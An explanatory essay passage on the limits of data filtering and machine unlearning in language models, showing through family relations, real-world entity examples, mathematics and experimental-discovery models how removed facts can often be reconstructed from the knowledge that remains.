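Tom and Ruth are siblings, and siblings usually have the same mother, so facts 1 and 2 point to Joan. Facts 3 and 4 also point to her, because a father's wife is usually the mother of his children. Half-siblings and second marriages are exceptions to these rules, but both rules would rarely lead to the wrong woman in the same family.

If the developer also deletes fact 1, a model can still infer the answer from the marriage. To block both routes, the developer has to delete at least one fact from each pair, such as facts 1 and 4, and so loses two harmless facts to hide one other fact. The developer must also find places where a deleted fact is stated in reverse, such as "Ruth is Joan's daughter."

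*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) considers a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model still knows by using a given set of rules, such as the two about families. Forgetting only the fact itself counts as superficial unlearning. Since a model could meet this definition by forgetting everything, the paper also looks for the smallest set of facts the model must forget.

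*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives examples with real facts. One model had to forget that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. Its uncertainty about that fact, measured as entropy, rose from 0.41 to 1.21. But it remained more certain that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.73) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (entropy 0.36). Together, these two facts imply the one the model was supposed to forget.

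In another example, the deleted fact was that Bridgewater Township in New Jersey is in Somerset County. The model retained the facts that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Together, these make the deleted fact likely but not certain, since neighboring towns can be in different counties. A search for strict logical implications would miss such a clue.

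More recent work covers longer chains and other kinds of logic. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests six types of inference, including cases where a conclusion combines what two statements have in common. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backward from the fact to be removed to find which supporting facts must also go. It notes that common tests of unlearning check whether a model still states the deleted fact, but not whether the fact can be reconstructed from related knowledge.

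In unlearning experiments, the model once trained on the deleted fact, so a correct answer may come from a remaining trace of it rather than from deduction. Filtering experiments avoid this problem because the model never saw the fact. In both cases, though, the remaining facts can imply the one that was removed. If a developer removes every sentence naming Joan as Ruth's mother but keeps the four other facts, the corpus still implies that she is, even if a model has to write out its reasoning to reach that answer.

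### Why derivable facts are the hardest to withhold

The family example is easy to fix because it involves only four facts. In mathematics, the supporting facts are definitions and methods that a model needs for many other purposes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that 2.345754 is less than 8.754. A model that has learned how decimals work can figure this out even if no training document compares those two numbers. A developer could prevent that only by keeping the model from learning decimals.

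The same applies to results that are much harder to derive. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. Models also contributed to a construction, published by OpenAI, showing that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. No document contained these results beforehand, so they were absent from the training data as completely as any filter could have made them. The models still had centuries of related mathematics to work from.

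If a developer removed every document about a known theorem but kept the rest of mathematics, a model trained on that data would have to derive the theorem as if nobody had proved it. The theorem might be easier to derive than one that is actually unproved, because the remaining documents could contain results that build on it. Removing the theorem's statement and proof only increases the computation a model needs to derive it, and that protection weakens as models improve.

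People can also check a derived answer without the missing documents. If a model produces ten proofs and nine are wrong, a mathematician or a proof-checking program can find the right one. Likewise, in the hidden-city experiment, anyone with a map could confirm that the distances fitted Paris.

Facts that depend on an experiment or a record are harder to infer from other documents. The year a novel came out is as arbitrary as a birthday. Experimental results are somewhat more predictable. Researchers may expect from biology that a new drug will lower blood pressure, but they need a trial to learn by how much and with what side effects. A filter that removes every report of the trial removes the only source of those findings, although other documents may still make some results seem more likely than others.

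Uzunoglu and colleagues studied these partly predictable facts. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and to propose changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given activity. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The models made some discoveries, so a model can sometimes predict an experimental result it has never read about.

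They explain how often this happens by sorting statements missing from the training data into two groups. Most are arbitrary and almost certainly false. A few are plausible candidates, because the training data make them likelier without settling whether they are true. If a fraction γ of the model's guesses among these candidates are true, then

true guesses / false guesses = γ / (1 − γ)

The model produces one false statement for each discovery when γ is one-half, and four when γ is one-fifth. The researchers present this ratio as an exchange rate between discovery and hallucination, since a model that proposes unseen statements will produce both.

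The number of discoveries also depends on how many training facts appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues had used the same quantity to predict how often a model gets birthdays wrong. A corpus full of facts that appear once probably leaves many similar facts out, so a well-calibrated model gives more probability to statements it has not seen. Let μ be the share of training statements that appear once, α and β the lowest and highest probabilities that a plausible candidate is true, and ρ the share of the model's unseen statements that fall in the arbitrary group. For a well-calibrated model and a large corpus, the expected share of its output that is both new and true lies roughly between

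α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ

For example, if μ is 20 percent, α is 10 percent, β is 50 percent and ρ is one-half, between 1 and 10 percent of the output would be discoveries. In the experiments, models trained on data with more single-mention facts did make more discoveries, in both fields and in two families of models. The researchers didn't test deliberately removed facts, but removed and undiscovered facts are both absent from the training data, so the same reasoning should apply to both.

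False guesses are the main obstacle for someone trying to recover a removed experimental result. A model might list the right chemical formula among five candidates, but nobody could tell which one was right without the deleted paper or a laboratory. Filtering is therefore more useful for experimental knowledge than for mathematics, even when a model can guess some of the answers. It protects less if the experiment is cheap, because a person could test all five candidates.

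Results from AI agents working on research problems also suggest that models depend on having read about experiments. *InquiTree* (2026) tested agents on problems from 30 papers, some published before the models' training cutoffs and some after, and the agents did worse on the later papers. The sample is small, and several of the cutoff dates are estimates. The result may also not hold for newer systems, because tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 are well behind the current best.

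Some discoveries are hard to place in either group. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) separates general relativity into the assumptions Einstein arrived at and the consequences that follow from them, and argues that models are quickly getting better at deducing consequences but have no way to come up with new assumptions when there is little data. If that is right, removing only the consequences of relativity from the training data would achieve little, but removing the assumptions could work for longer. The new mathematical results don't settle whether Zahavy is right, because in mathematics the assumptions are given in advance.

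Most technical subjects contain some knowledge that can be derived from other subjects and some that can't. An engineering handbook, for example, contains formulas that follow from physics and tables of material strengths that had to be measured. If a developer removed the handbook and every document like it, a capable model could probably derive many of the formulas from the physics left in its training data, but it would have to guess the values in the tables.
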